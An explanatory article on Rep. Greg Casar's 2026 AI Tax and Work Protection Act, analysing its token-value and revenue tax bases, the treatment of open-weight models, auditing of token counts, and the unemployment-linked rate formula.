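# The AI Tax and Work Protection Act: Rep. Greg Casar's 2026 bill to tax AI and fund jobs

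## What the bill proposes and where it came from

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044) is a US House bill that would tax large artificial intelligence companies and spend the money on creating jobs. Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it on August 6, 2026, with fellow Democrats Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California. A company would owe a percentage of the market value of the AI usage it supplies or a percentage of its revenue from AI services, whichever was greater, and both percentages would rise with unemployment. The proceeds would go into a trust fund (an account reserved by law for one purpose) and pay for a new Work Protection Administration inside the Department of Labor. The agency would make grants for work such as building housing, modernizing infrastructure and caring for children and the elderly. States, cities, tribes, nonprofits,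 unions and educational institutions could receive the grants, according to Casar's office in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

### The terms

The bill's official title describes a tax on "artificial intelligence token usage". Before a language model can work on a text, software splits the text into pieces called tokens. A short common word is usually one token, while a long or rare word may be split into several. In English, a token averages roughly three-quarters of a word. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that the bill defines tokens broadly, as discrete units of data. This may be because models that handle images and sound split those into tokens too.

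AI companies already count tokens because they commonly bill business customers by the token. At $10 per million tokens, for example, a customer whose software uses 500 million tokens in a month owes $5,000. Much of the appeal of a token tax is that it could be based on these existing counts.

Tokens have no standard size. Each developer decides how its software divides text, so the same paragraph might come to 100 tokens at one company and 130 at another. If the government charged a fixed sum per token, a company could lower its tax by making its tokens longer. Casar knew about this problem from the beginning, and much of the bill is designed to address it.

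The tax would apply to foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers use to build many products. The same model can support a chatbot, a programming assistant and a bank's customer-service line. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced*, those who develop such a model or sell access to one would owe the tax. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt, according to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary on a website that tracks legislation.

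Open-weight models need separate treatment because there is no sale to tax. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that store what it learns in training. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish them, so anyone with the right hardware can download the model and run it without paying the developer. The sponsors would instead charge the company that uses an open-weight model, but only if it uses the model to reduce what it spends on its workforce.

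The tax is legally an excise tax, a tax on a particular good, service or activity, like the federal taxes on gasoline, cigarettes and airline tickets. The seller owes it even in a year when it loses money. This matters a lot for AI because a developer can have very large sales and still spend more than it earns, and a tax on profits would collect nothing from such a company.

The last term is the U-4 unemployment rate, one of several that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Labor Department's data agency, publishes. The familiar rate, U-3, counts people who have no job and have looked for one in the past four weeks, so it can fall when people give up looking. U-4 also counts people who want work and looked for it within the past year, but stopped because they think no job is available. Leddy reports only that the bill links the tax to unemployment as the Bureau publishes it; PRIA identifies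 the measure as U-4. U-4 seems the better choice for a bill about people whose occupations may shrink, since U-3 would miss workers who stop looking because they conclude that their line of work is gone.

### From magazine article to bill

Casar was a labor organizer before entering Congress and represents a district that runs from East Austin to the West Side of San Antonio. He chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the organized left wing of the House Democrats, and Foushee is also a member. Common Dreams reported that in the week he introduced the bill, he was also urging fellow Democrats to refuse campaign support from AI industry lobbyists.

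Casar (2026) first set out the plan in print on May 28, 2026, in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, published in the magazine *The American Prospect*. He argued that businesses justify their AI spending by promising to spend less on labor, and that they mean to lay people off whether or not the technology is good enough yet to replace them. He pointed to a forecast of Great Depression-scale unemployment by the head of the AI company Anthropic, and noted that the software company Intuit had cut thousands of jobs that same week, citing AI. He complained that the only major AI proposal Washington had advanced so far in this Congress was a failed attempt to stop the states from regulating the industry. He proposed a tax on AI to pay for a federal jobs program.

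Four weeks later, on June 24, Rep. Valerie Foushee and Casar introduced a much smaller bill, the AI Workforce Impact Study Act. It would direct the Government Accountability Office, which audits and investigates for Congress, to study how AI has affected American jobs since 2022. The office would estimate how many jobs AI has eliminated and created, broken down by place, industry, occupation, sex and race. It would also examine how employers use AI to monitor workers and identify gaps in existing federal statistics. Its report would be due within a year of the bill becoming law. Foushee had already published her own report on the subject in 2025. According to her office's *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce AI Workforce Impact Study Act* (2026), that report found that AI was cited as a factor in 54,694 job losses that year, about one in twenty of the more than 1.1 million job cuts announced overall.

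Six weeks after proposing that the government's auditors study whether AI is destroying jobs, Casar proposed taxing AI for destroying them. He had already said in the May article that he would rather prepare for a jobs crisis that never comes than face one unprepared. The tax can also work without the study's findings, because its rate depends on a published unemployment figure and nobody has to establish how many of the unemployed lost their jobs to AI. Some of the study bill's purpose carried over. PRIA lists $20 million a year from 2027 through 2031 for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to measure AI's effects on work, including lower pay, shorter hours and more temporary jobs.

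Before the tax bill, Jacobs had also co-introduced legislation under which big companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Labor Department when they lay people off because of AI, according to the Fortune article *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

The three introduced H.R. 10044 on Thursday, August 6. The Congressional Record (2026), the official journal of Congress, lists the bill as referred first to the Education and Workforce Committee and also to Ways and Means, the House's tax-writing committee. Casar sits on Education and Workforce but not on Ways and Means. House rules require sponsors to name the part of the Constitution that allows their bill. Casar named the clause on regulating commerce rather than the clause that grants the power to tax, which the sponsor of a housing tax credit cited the same day. This probably matters little, since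 courts judge a law by what it does and not by the clause its sponsor picked.

Some sources give other dates for the bill's introduction. In an announcement dated August 7, Casar spoke of introducing the bill "today", but MLex had already reported the sponsors' statement in *US House Democrats introduce bill to tax AI companies, offset layoffs* (2026) at 20:18 GMT on August 6, mid-afternoon in Washington. Fortune's September 1 article placed the introduction "earlier this month", which would literally mean September, but the bill dates from August. By then it had a fourth backer, Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, whom the Congressional Record (2026) lists among the added sponsors for August 20. The bill is separate from the proposal to halt the development of superintelligent AI that humans cannot control, which Common Dreams covered in *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs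 From Building Machines'* (2026) on September 3.

### What changed between May and August

The bill keeps the core of Casar's May plan. He wanted to tax AI itself rather than profits, so that the tax would raise money even if employers started firing people before AI companies were profitable, and he wanted the AI providers to pay it. He also argued that the tax code favors automation, because an employer owes payroll tax on a worker's wages but nothing comparable on the software that replaces the worker. His office made nearly the same argument in August.

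In May, Casar proposed measuring AI use by both tokens and the computing power used to train and run the models, so that a company could not escape the tax by redefining its tokens. The bill replaces computing power with revenue for the same purpose. In an August interview with the New York Times's DealBook, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar said that taxing the higher of tokens and revenue would stop companies from "gaming the system" by changing what a token is.

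The bill also taxes the market value of tokens, whereas the article discussed their number. This already stops companies from lowering their tax simply by using fewer, longer tokens, since a company that makes its tokens twice as long will presumably charge twice as much for each. The tax on revenue covers cases that tokens handle badly, such as a company that stops billing by the token and charges a flat fee for each finished task. Companies' accountants also already calculate revenue, while a tax on computing power would probably have needed new rules about what to meter and where. But a tax on revenue doesn't apply until a model makes sales, while a tax on computing power would have reached training, which takes enormous computing power long before the model earns anything.

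The bill no longer seems to include Casar's idea of charging more for AI that big corporations use than for AI that individuals use. Osmonbekov and PRIA both describe percentages that vary only with unemployment. They start at 2% of the value of tokens and 3% of revenue while unemployment is at 5% or less. The seller's size still matters, since the sponsors present the bill as a tax on large AI companies, whoever their customers are. The open-weight rule is the only provision under which the customer's conduct determines whether anyone owes tax, and the May article did not mention open-weight models.

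The bill kept the adjustable rate but sets it differently. Casar's model in May was the Universal Service Fund, a federal program that makes telephone companies subsidize service for low-income households. Its managers reset the fee every quarter to raise the amount the program needs, so the fee would have to double if the companies' taxable revenue fell by half. The bill instead uses a formula that sets the tax rate according to an unemployment rate, with no revenue target. If AI sales fell by half while unemployment stayed the same, the Work Protection Administration's income would also fall by half.

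That loosens the link to the goal Casar set in the article, which was to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them. A Universal Service Fund for jobs would have had to estimate how many jobs AI had eliminated, calculate the cost of replacing them and set the tax to match. Nobody can currently make that estimate reliably, as the study bill implies. The unemployment rate is a cruder measure, but it is already published, and officials would not have to argue over it every quarter. However, the tax would also rise in a recession that had nothing to do with AI.

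The bill's spending side was inspired by the New Deal's Works Progress Administration (WPA), which employed millions of Americans between 1935 and 1943, and the proposed Work Protection Administration shares its initials. In May, Casar cited the WPA as proof that the government can create many jobs quickly when it decides to, though he acknowledged that it had flaws to learn from. The WPA put people on its own payroll, while the new agency would give grants to other bodies to do the hiring.

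Casar has continued to prefer jobs to cash payments or retraining. He told DealBook that he finds a small universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, "dystopic", because Americans want to contribute. In both the article and the interview, he compared relying on retraining alone during mass unemployment to offering swimming lessons on the Titanic. The article still supported retraining alongside job creation, and so does the bill, within a limit. PRIA puts that limit at 20% of the trust fund's money in any year, to be spent through existing federal training programs.

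## Who would pay the tax and how it is calculated

The sponsors say the tax would fall on "big AI companies". PRIA gives the most detailed account of which companies those are, though its summary appears to be machine-written and contains two different lists. One covers companies that develop a foundation model, sell access to one or modify one. The other has "transfer" in place of "modify". If modifying a model counts, thousands of ordinary businesses could owe the tax, because many companies fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on their own documents or customer conversations.

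The sponsors' announcement gives no dollar figure for "big". PRIA mentions no minimum revenue, but it refers to "large foundation models", so the bill may apply the tax based on the size of the model rather than the company. If so, a ten-person startup that resells access to a leading model would owe the tax, but a giant software company that builds only small models would not. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Irwin, Wu and Barez for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues for research on token taxes and proposes charging only AI companies above a set revenue, to protect small and medium-sized businesses.

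If the exemption for some research and nonprofit uses depends on the use rather than the organization, sellers will have to find out what their customers are doing. For example, a university's chemistry lab and its admissions office may well use the same model through the same account.

### The larger of two amounts

The token measure is a percentage of the fair market value of the tokens a company's models process. The revenue measure is a percentage of what customers pay the company for AI services, plus certain dealings with affiliated companies. If V is the market value of the tokens and R is revenue and affiliate dealings together, then at the starting rates:

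tax = the larger of 0.02 × V and 0.03 × R

The two amounts are equal when V is 1.5 times R. The token measure therefore governs only when a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its taxable revenue. Three invented companies, each processing tokens worth $1 billion a year at market prices, show the range:

| Company | Taxable revenue | 2% of token value | 3% of revenue | Tax owed |
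|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges market price for all usage | $1 billion | $20 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Gives away 60% of usage | $400 million | $20 million | $12 million | $20 million |
| Gives away everything | $0 | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |

If a company charges market price for everything, its tokens are worth about as much as its revenue, so it would always be taxed on the revenue measure. Despite the bill's official title, most companies that sell AI by the token would in effect pay a 3% revenue tax. Osmonbekov reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3% federal tax on revenue from model usage, calling it reasonable although it was not in his economic interest.

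The company that gives away 60% of its usage, perhaps through a free chatbot, pays $20 million, or 5% of its revenue. The token measure applies once free usage is worth more than half of what customers pay, or more than $200 million for this company. Flat-rate subscriptions can have the same effect. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and uses $50 worth of tokens adds $50 to V but only $20 to R.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a tax on AI revenue and a tax on tokens as separate options. It notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Casar's bill combines the two options, and either one would apply to all three companies.

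This assumes that free tokens count. PRIA's summary refers to tokens "processed", but Casar's office refers to the value of the tokens that companies "sell". In his DealBook interview, which MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026) reposted, Casar also described both measures as ways to gauge how much AI companies are selling. If only sold tokens count, the $600 million of free usage would be excluded and the token measure would hardly ever exceed the revenue measure. PRIA's wording is more plausible because it gives the token measure a practical effect.

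A literal tax on tokens processed would also cover the many tokens that AI companies process for themselves. Their engineers use the company's own models to write software, and training consists largely of running trillions of tokens through a model. The engineers' usage has a market price, since outside customers pay for the same thing, but training has no comparable price because nobody sells it by the token.

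The affiliate rule addresses underpriced sales between related companies. Suppose a technology group's AI division supplies its model to a sister company for a nominal $1 million, and the sister company builds it into office software that brings in $500 million. Without the rule, the AI division would have only $1 million of revenue to tax. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational companies already avoid tax by moving ownership of digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. Even with the rule, someone must still decide how much of a $30 office subscription pays for the AI inside it.

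### Can anyone say what a token is?

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the center-right American Action Forum think tank, doubts that a token tax can work at all. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (May 2026), he said, "If you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble," and asked how anyone could identify one token in a digital world where people can endlessly divide and rearrange things.

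He was speaking before Casar's bill existed, and his objection is strongest against a fixed tax per token. Tom Steyer had proposed one while running for governor of California, at an unspecified fraction of a cent for each unit of data. The fraction would have to be extremely small. A tax of one hundredth of a cent per token comes to $100 per million tokens, which is ten times the price of a model that sells at $10 per million. To match Casar's 2% on that model, the tax would have to be one fifty-thousandth of a cent per token. Any company could also halve a per-token tax by making its tokens twice as long.

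In the interview that TaxProf Blog excerpted, Casar answers such gaming with the rule that a company pays on whichever measure is higher. For paid usage, taxing market value is enough to prevent it. If a developer charges $1 to process a document, the market value is $1 whether the document counts as 500 tokens or 1,000, so a tax on that value doesn't depend on how a token is defined.

Free usage has no price, so Holtz-Eakin's problem returns here, because companies and the Treasury could disagree about what the tokens are worth. A developer's public price list is an obvious place to start, but big customers negotiate discounts, developers usually charge less for the text a model reads than for the text it writes, and a free chatbot may run a slower model that the company doesn't sell separately. If the company in the table that gives away $600 million of usage persuaded the Treasury that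 this usage was worth only $300 million, the value of its tokens would fall to $700 million and its tax from $20 million to $14 million. Under the revenue measure, it would owe at least $12 million, so Casar's rule limits what it could save by undervaluing its free usage to $8 million.

Irwin and colleagues raise the related problem that the same sentence takes different numbers of tokens in different languages. They would set separate tax rates for different model families and languages. Separate rates are less necessary under a tax on value, although customers whose language splits into more tokens would pay more for the same text, and therefore more tax.

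Taxing value also has a drawback, because the tax falls when prices fall. Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax to a tax on computing power partly because they think it would be steadier. In their example, a developer improves its model so that it can write the same 1,000 tokens of website code with half the computation. They argue that a tax on computation would fall by half, while the token tax would rightly stay the same because the code replaces as much human work as before. But the tax they propose is a percentage of the price, like Casar's, so it would also fall by half if competition forced the developer to pass its savings on to customers. Only a fixed sum per token would stay the same, and that design is the most exposed to Holtz-Eakin's objection. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* makes a similar complaint about taxing the computing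 power used in training, since the amount to tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

### Open-weight models

A company that deploys an open-weight model would owe the tax only if it used the model "to reduce workforce costs", in the sponsors' words. According to Leddy, Rep. Sara Jacobs said that the bill would tax certain uses of AI, "especially when they lead to job cuts". The open-weight rule fits that description better than any other part of the bill. A bank that buys access to a private model would pay whatever tax the seller passes on, whether or not it cuts jobs.

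Proving the reason for a job cut would be hard. Suppose an insurer has 200 claims handlers, installs an open-weight model and has 180 a year later. The reason is clear if it dismissed 20 people and announced that AI had replaced them, but it might instead have lost customers or moved some of the work to a contractor. Job losses to AI would be even harder to prove at a growing insurer. It might hire 10 handlers instead of the 40 it would have hired without the model, so its payroll would rise even though the model had saved it 30 salaries.

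The Treasury could ask for company documents, such as the business case that managers wrote before they bought the hardware, but companies would soon learn to write those differently. It could compare payroll with output before and after the company deployed the model, but output per worker changes for many reasons. Or it could presume that an employer owes the tax if its headcount falls after it deploys a model, unless the employer shows another cause. That would be simpler to run, but a company's lawyers could usually find another cause.

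The money at stake may not justify investigating why the 20 handlers left. The insurer sells no AI services, so the token measure would presumably apply. Say its model processes 50 billion tokens a month, and hosting companies charge $0.50 per million tokens for the same model. That usage is worth $300,000 a year, and 2% of that is $6,000. If each handler cost $60,000 a year, the insurer has saved $1.2 million a year. A serious investigation would cost the government far more than $6,000.

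Investigators would also need to know that the model existed. Irwin and colleagues say companies that run their own models are an unsolved problem for their scheme, because no outside provider has records of the usage. They suggest research into an international registry of advanced AI chips and into hardware that can report how its owner uses it. Investigators might learn from such a registry that the insurer owned the chips, but not why 20 people no longer worked there.

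The rule therefore gives employers a reason to switch to open-weight models. A company that uses a private model pays the tax through higher prices if the seller passes it on, but one that runs an open-weight model owes nothing unless the government can show that it saved on labor.

### Resale and foreign models

Many businesses buy access to AI models through a cloud company, such as Amazon or Microsoft, rather than directly from the developer. As PRIA describes the tax, both the developer and the cloud company would owe it. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 million and the cloud company passes $70 million on to the developer, a 3% tax would be $3 million for the cloud company and $2.1 million for the developer, or $5.1 million in total. If the developer made the same $100 million sale directly, the tax would be $3 million. The tax might apply a third time if a startup builds a legal-research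 product on the model and sells it to law firms.

Countries with a value-added tax avoid this pile-up by letting each company subtract the tax its suppliers charged. Casar's bill may include such a credit, but neither PRIA nor the sponsors' announcement mentions one. Irwin and colleagues instead propose taxing only final consumption and exempting sales between businesses. That would suit a general tax on AI, but it would defeat the purpose of this one, because the employers Casar worries about are business customers.

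The tax liability as PRIA describes it doesn't depend on nationality, so a foreign developer selling to Americans over the internet would presumably owe the tax too. It would be harder to collect from a company with no American office or bank account. Collecting from an American cloud company that resells a foreign model would be much easier, since the cloud company is itself a seller.

The two sets of rules conflict when an American hosting company runs an open-weight model from a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek and sells access to it. The hosting company would be liable because it sells access to a foundation model. But its customers are arguably the ones deploying an open-weight model, and they would be liable only if they cut labor costs. If the open-weight rule takes precedence, a business could buy access to a Chinese model by the token and often pay no tax, while its competitor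 paid tax on an American one. If the rule for sellers takes precedence, the open-weight exemption helps only companies with the hardware and staff to run a model themselves.

Irwin and colleagues want governments to collect the tax where the user is, so that developers can't avoid it by running their models in a low-tax country and countries without an AI industry get some of the revenue. Under that rule, a US tax would cover a Chinese company's sales in Ohio but not an American company's sales in Germany. Taxing American developers on their worldwide sales would raise more money but put them at a disadvantage of up to three percentage points against foreign rivals abroad.

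### Checking the numbers

For companies taxed on revenue, the Internal Revenue Service would enforce the tax much like any other tax on sales, by examining contracts and invoices. It would need only a rough token count, enough to show that the tokens were not worth more than one and a half times revenue.

Companies near or above that line are harder to check, because only the provider sees how its software splits a text. Irwin and colleagues describe what a provider trying to evade the tax could do. It could choose among several valid ways of splitting the same text and report a low count. It could also secretly run a cheaper model than the one it names, or omit from its count hidden reasoning, the preliminary work that some models do before they answer. Providers also have an incentive to overcount when they bill customers, so a dishonest one would want high counts on its invoices and low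 counts on its tax return. Comparing the two is a check that needs no new technology.

For cases where that isn't enough, Irwin and colleagues propose a staged audit. The cloud company that runs the model would keep its own token records, and the tax authority would compare them with the developer's reports. If this failed, the authority would charge a "norm" rate based on average usage for that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway. As a last resort, the developer would have to show outside auditors how its model produces text.

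Irwin and colleagues rate the token tax highly for ease of auditing in their comparison of possible taxes, but they concede elsewhere in the paper that the first two stages are unsolved problems. For now, a token tax would depend on the last resort, which companies are likely to oppose to protect their trade secrets. The plan also needs the cloud company to be independent of the developer, but Google, for example, runs its own models in its own data centers. Irwin and colleagues would put the same duties on a combined company, which would then be checking itself. *Token Taxes*, the version for another machine-learning conference, ICLR, has the same three stages but makes the bolder claim that such taxes can effectively reduce AI's economic risks. The ICML version argues only that researchers should prioritize studying them.

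Some of the technical work is further along than this suggests. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which an auditor estimates the average number of tokens a model uses to encode a piece of text, then uses that estimate to judge the provider's reports. The auditor needed only about 70 queries to identify a dishonest provider reliably. But the method requires access to the model, so it belongs to the last stage of Irwin and colleagues' plan. It also tests only whether the provider counts the tokens in each answer correctly, so it would not detect answers left off the provider's tax return.

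*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to audit bills for software that sends requests to AI models through brokers. These bills can count one request twice and omit another. In the proposed system, the provider signs a digital receipt for each request, and an auditor can check that the bill includes every receipt once. In tests on five models, the system handled between 94.4% and 107.4% of the normal volume of work and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to each request, so overhead is evidently not the main obstacle.

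Their mathematical guarantee covers only requests with authenticated evidence, so an auditor has nothing to check if the provider signs no receipt. Business customers have good reason to insist on receipts because they want to deduct the expense from their taxes, but people using a free chatbot don't. Free usage is where the token measure is most likely to determine what a company owes.

### When the tax would start and who could suspend it

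PRIA reports that the tax would be annual and would cover transactions starting one year after the bill became law. If the bill had become law the day Casar introduced it, the tax would have begun in August 2027. PRIA reports that training programs could draw on the trust fund from fiscal year 2027, which ends on September 30, 2027. Even then, nearly the whole fiscal year would have passed before the fund could receive any AI tax.

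The delay would give the Treasury time to write the rules with the Commerce and Labor departments. It would also give customers time to pay for several years of AI in advance. If the revenue measure counts money when the company receives it, these payments would not be included, and in later years the company would report tokens but little revenue. The token measure would still apply, so prepayment would lower the tax from 3% to 2%. The Treasury could prevent this by counting revenue when the customer uses the service.

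According to PRIA, the Treasury could also suspend or adjust the tax in extraordinary national emergencies. Because the tax is designed to rise with unemployment, a pandemic or financial crisis that put millions out of work would raise the rate while giving AI companies their best argument for suspending it. If the Treasury agreed, the Work Protection Administration would lose its income just as more people needed the jobs. Much would depend on what counts as extraordinary. Presidents have declared dozens of national emergencies since the 1970s, but the sponsors presumably don't mean to include most of these, which were declared to impose sanctions on foreign governments and individuals.

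## How the tax rate rises with unemployment

The starting rates, 2% of token value and 3% of revenue, apply while U-4 is at 5.0% or less. Above that, according to PRIA, both rates rise under formulas in the bill, but PRIA does not give them. Osmonbekov and Casar's office say only that the rates rise with unemployment, and none of the three mentions a maximum. Without the formulas, readers cannot calculate from these accounts what a company would owe at a U-4 of 6% or 25%.

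Casar's office says the rate rises so that the program "can grow if the need for jobs grows". One way to judge the formulas against this aim is to calculate the percentages that would keep the same amount of money for each unemployed person if AI sales didn't change. These benchmarks, which are not the bill's figures, rise in proportion to U-4. They would be 4% and 6% at a U-4 of 10%, 6% and 9% at 15%, and 10% and 15% at 25%.

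Even that slope would fall short of the goal in Casar's May article, which was to create enough jobs to keep AI from raising the unemployment rate at all. Suppose the normal unemployment rate is 5%. At 6%, one worker in a hundred needs a replacement job, and at 10%, five do. Between those two rates, the number of unemployed people grows by two-thirds, but the number of replacement jobs needed grows fivefold. A tax meant to fund those jobs would have to rise steeply just above 5%, unless AI sales grew fast enough to make up the difference.

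The formulas also affect which of the two measures a company pays on. At the starting rates, a company pays on the token measure once it gives away more than a third of its usage. That threshold stays the same if both rates double, to 4% and 6%. But if each rate rises by two points, to 4% and 5%, the threshold falls to a fifth, and more companies with popular free chatbots would pay on the token measure.

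A formula that raises the tax rate in steps would make small errors in the unemployment estimate expensive. If the revenue rate jumped by a full percentage point when U-4 went from 5.0% to 5.1%, a company with $20 billion of AI revenue would owe another $200 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates unemployment from a survey of roughly 60,000 households, and a monthly change of a tenth of a point is well within the survey's margin of error. A smooth formula would avoid the jump, and averaging several months would reduce the noise.

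### Where U-4 stands

The Bureau calls the people whom U-4 adds "discouraged workers". It calculates the rate as:

U-4 = (unemployed + discouraged workers) ÷ (labor force + discouraged workers)

If the tax were in force today, companies would almost certainly pay the starting rates. U-3, the familiar unemployment rate, was 4.0% in November 2026, or 6.8 million people in a labor force of about 170 million. There have been around half a million discouraged workers in recent years, which would put U-4 at about 4.3%. For U-4 to reach 5% with U-3 unchanged, there would have to be about 1.8 million discouraged workers, more than the peak of 1.3 million after the 2008 financial crisis.

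The 5% threshold is low enough that the higher rates would have applied in 2005, a year of steady economic growth, when U-4 averaged about 5.4%. They would also have applied from early 2008 until around the end of 2016. Casar, however, told DealBook in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog that the tax starts low and then "ramps up if A.I. starts to cause significant job loss".

U-4 went far above the threshold in the two worst episodes of this century, reaching about 10.5% in October 2009 and about 15% in April 2020. If the rates rose in proportion to U-4, the revenue rate would have been a little over 6% in 2009 and 9% in 2020. Whether any company would have paid those rates depends on which months the formula uses.

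### From job losses to grants

PRIA does not say which period's unemployment sets the rate for each year's tax. The obvious candidates are the average for the year being taxed and the average for the year before. They can give very different answers, as these approximate figures show:

| Tax year | Average U-4 that year | Average U-4 the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| 2009 | 9.7% | 6.1% |
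| 2010 | 10.3% | 9.7% |
| 2020 | 8.4% | 3.9% |
| 2021 | 5.6% | 8.4% |

If the tax rate depended on the previous year's average unemployment, companies would have paid the starting rates throughout 2020, while the pandemic closed much of the economy, and a much higher rate in 2021, when employers were hiring again. Using the same year's average would fix this mismatch, but companies would not learn their tax rate until the following January, after they had set their prices and signed their contracts.

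Even after the rate goes up, the money takes time to arrive. Suppose employers lay off large numbers of people in March 2030. The Bureau surveys households about one week in March and publishes the result in early April. If the formula uses the previous year's average, the higher rate begins in January 2031. If the Treasury collects the tax after the end of the year, it gets the money in spring 2032. The Work Protection Administration then has to invite competing grant applications and choose among them, and the winners have to hire. The first extra jobs might appear in late 2032, more than two and a half years after the layoffs.

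The Treasury might be able to shorten this delay a lot. The government already collects some excise taxes, such as those on fuel and airline tickets, twice a month. If the formula used the latest quarter's U-4, the Bureau would have the April to June average in early July, and the new rate could apply from July to September. The money could then reach the agency in October, and grants might begin early in 2031, less than a year after the layoffs.

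That is still slow for a short recession. American recessions since 1945 have lasted about ten months on average, and the one in 2020 lasted two. The delay matters less after a deep slump, because jobs recover long after output does. The recession that began in late 2007 ended in June 2009, but U-4 stayed above 5% for another seven years.

A reserve would help with the delay. The tax would bring in money even when unemployment is low, so the agency could save part of it to spend as soon as layoffs began. PRIA mentions no requirement to do this, and it reports that the agency would give priority to permanent, full-time jobs. If the agency committed its income to permanent salaries, it would have little left to save.

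Permanent jobs are also hard to fund with a tax whose rate falls when unemployment does. The Bureau counts anyone who did at least an hour of paid work in the survey week as employed, so every unemployed person hired with a grant lowers U-4. If U-4 were 10% and the agency's grants moved two in every hundred workers from unemployment into jobs, U-4 would fall to about 8% and the tax rate would fall with it. Unless AI sales had grown in the meantime, the tax would then raise less money, while the new employees would still need to be paid.

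### The wrong unemployment

The reported rule raises the tax rate when unemployment rises, whatever the cause. AI companies would have faced a higher rate in 2009 because of the housing and banking crash, and in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

One argument for accepting this is that people who lose their jobs in an ordinary recession need work as much as people replaced by software. Another is that a rule that depended on the cause would lead to a dispute over every layoff. But then the higher rate is hard to defend as a charge for damage that AI companies did. It looks more like a tax on one industry to fund a general jobs program.

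The tax applies to AI sales at any level of unemployment, so it would raise substantial revenue if AI sold very well as a tool that makes employees more productive, even if it didn't replace millions of jobs. A recession with some other cause would raise the rate on those sales. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, said in the sponsors' announcement that the tax "will raise little revenue" if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs. That would be true if AI were a weak product that few companies bought.

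The opposite error is also possible, since AI could do a lot of harm to workers without raising U-4 much. Suppose 1,000 translators lose their jobs to AI. A year later, 350 are looking for work and 50 have given up because they think there is none. Another 300 have found full-time jobs that pay less, 150 work part-time, 100 have retired early and 50 have gone back to college. U-4 counts only the first 400, and it will drop the 50 who gave up once a year has passed since they last looked for work, even if they still want a job.

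The broader U-5 rate adds other people who want a job and have looked within the past year, whatever their reason for stopping. U-6 also adds people who work part-time because they cannot find full-time work. U-6 would include some of the 150 part-timers, but the tax would need a threshold well above 5%, because U-6 is normally much higher than U-4. No unemployment rate would show that 300 people had taken a pay cut. As PRIA describes the rule, the Bureau's new studies of AI's effects on pay and hours would not change the tax either.

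The national unemployment rate can also hide local job losses. If a city of 500,000 workers lost 20,000 call-center jobs, its unemployment rate could rise by four percentage points, while the national rate would rise by about a hundredth of a point.

No single AI company can do much to change its own tax rate, because the rate depends on the national U-4 unemployment rate. A company that sells tutoring software would face the same increase as one that sells software to replace call-center staff. State unemployment insurance, by contrast, gives employers a reason to avoid layoffs, because an employer generally pays a higher tax when more of its former workers claim benefits.

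### Raising a tax in a downturn

Governments usually try to take less money out of the economy in a recession. Income tax does this automatically, since people who earn less owe less. Casar's tax rate would instead rise with unemployment, although the agency would spend the proceeds.

In the simplest textbook model, raising taxes and spending by the same amount still increases demand. Suppose the tax brings in an extra $10 billion and the agency spends it all on wages, which pays for $10 billion of work. If people spend half of every extra dollar, the new employees spend $5 billion, the people who receive that money spend $2.5 billion, and so on. Together with the original $10 billion, this adds $20 billion to demand. Taxpayers would have spent only half of the $10 billion they paid, so their spending falls by $5 billion, other people's then falls by $2.5 billion, and so on, for a total loss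 of $10 billion. Demand therefore rises by $10 billion overall. If the government borrowed the money instead, demand would rise by $20 billion.

But the taxpayers in that model are households. For AI companies, the result depends on what they would have done with the money. Taxing money they would have left in the bank or spent on imported chips would barely reduce American demand. If they would have spent all $10 billion on building American data centers, the $20 billion loss would cancel the gain. The grants might still create more jobs than the construction would have, because childcare and eldercare providers spend most of their budgets on staff.

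If the Treasury collects the higher tax in one year and the agency spends it the next, the tax reduces demand in the first year with no spending to offset it. A reserve would let the agency spend before the Treasury collects the higher tax.

### Other automatic triggers

Telephone companies' quarterly fee for the Universal Service Fund, Casar's model in May, comes from a simple division:

fee = expected costs ÷ expected revenue subject to the fee

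The fee has no natural limit. It was under 10% in the early 2000s and has gone above 30% in recent years, largely because customers moved from long-distance calls to internet services that do not count toward the fund. The rate of an AI tax built that way could also climb if companies found ways to shrink their taxable sales, and each increase would give them another reason to do so.

It would also invite a lawsuit. Opponents of the telephone fee argued that Congress had unconstitutionally handed its taxing power to an agency. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, but three justices dissented. If the law sets the rate by formula, an agency has much less to decide.

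Federal extended unemployment benefits are a closer comparison, since they also depend on an unemployment rate. They give people more weeks of payments after their regular benefits run out. Under one optional trigger, a state offers 13 extra weeks when its unemployment rate averages at least 6.5% over three months and is at least 10% higher than in the same months of either of the previous two years. At 8%, the extension is 20 weeks. Because the triggers use each state's own rate, a slump in one state can start payments there while the national rate is low.

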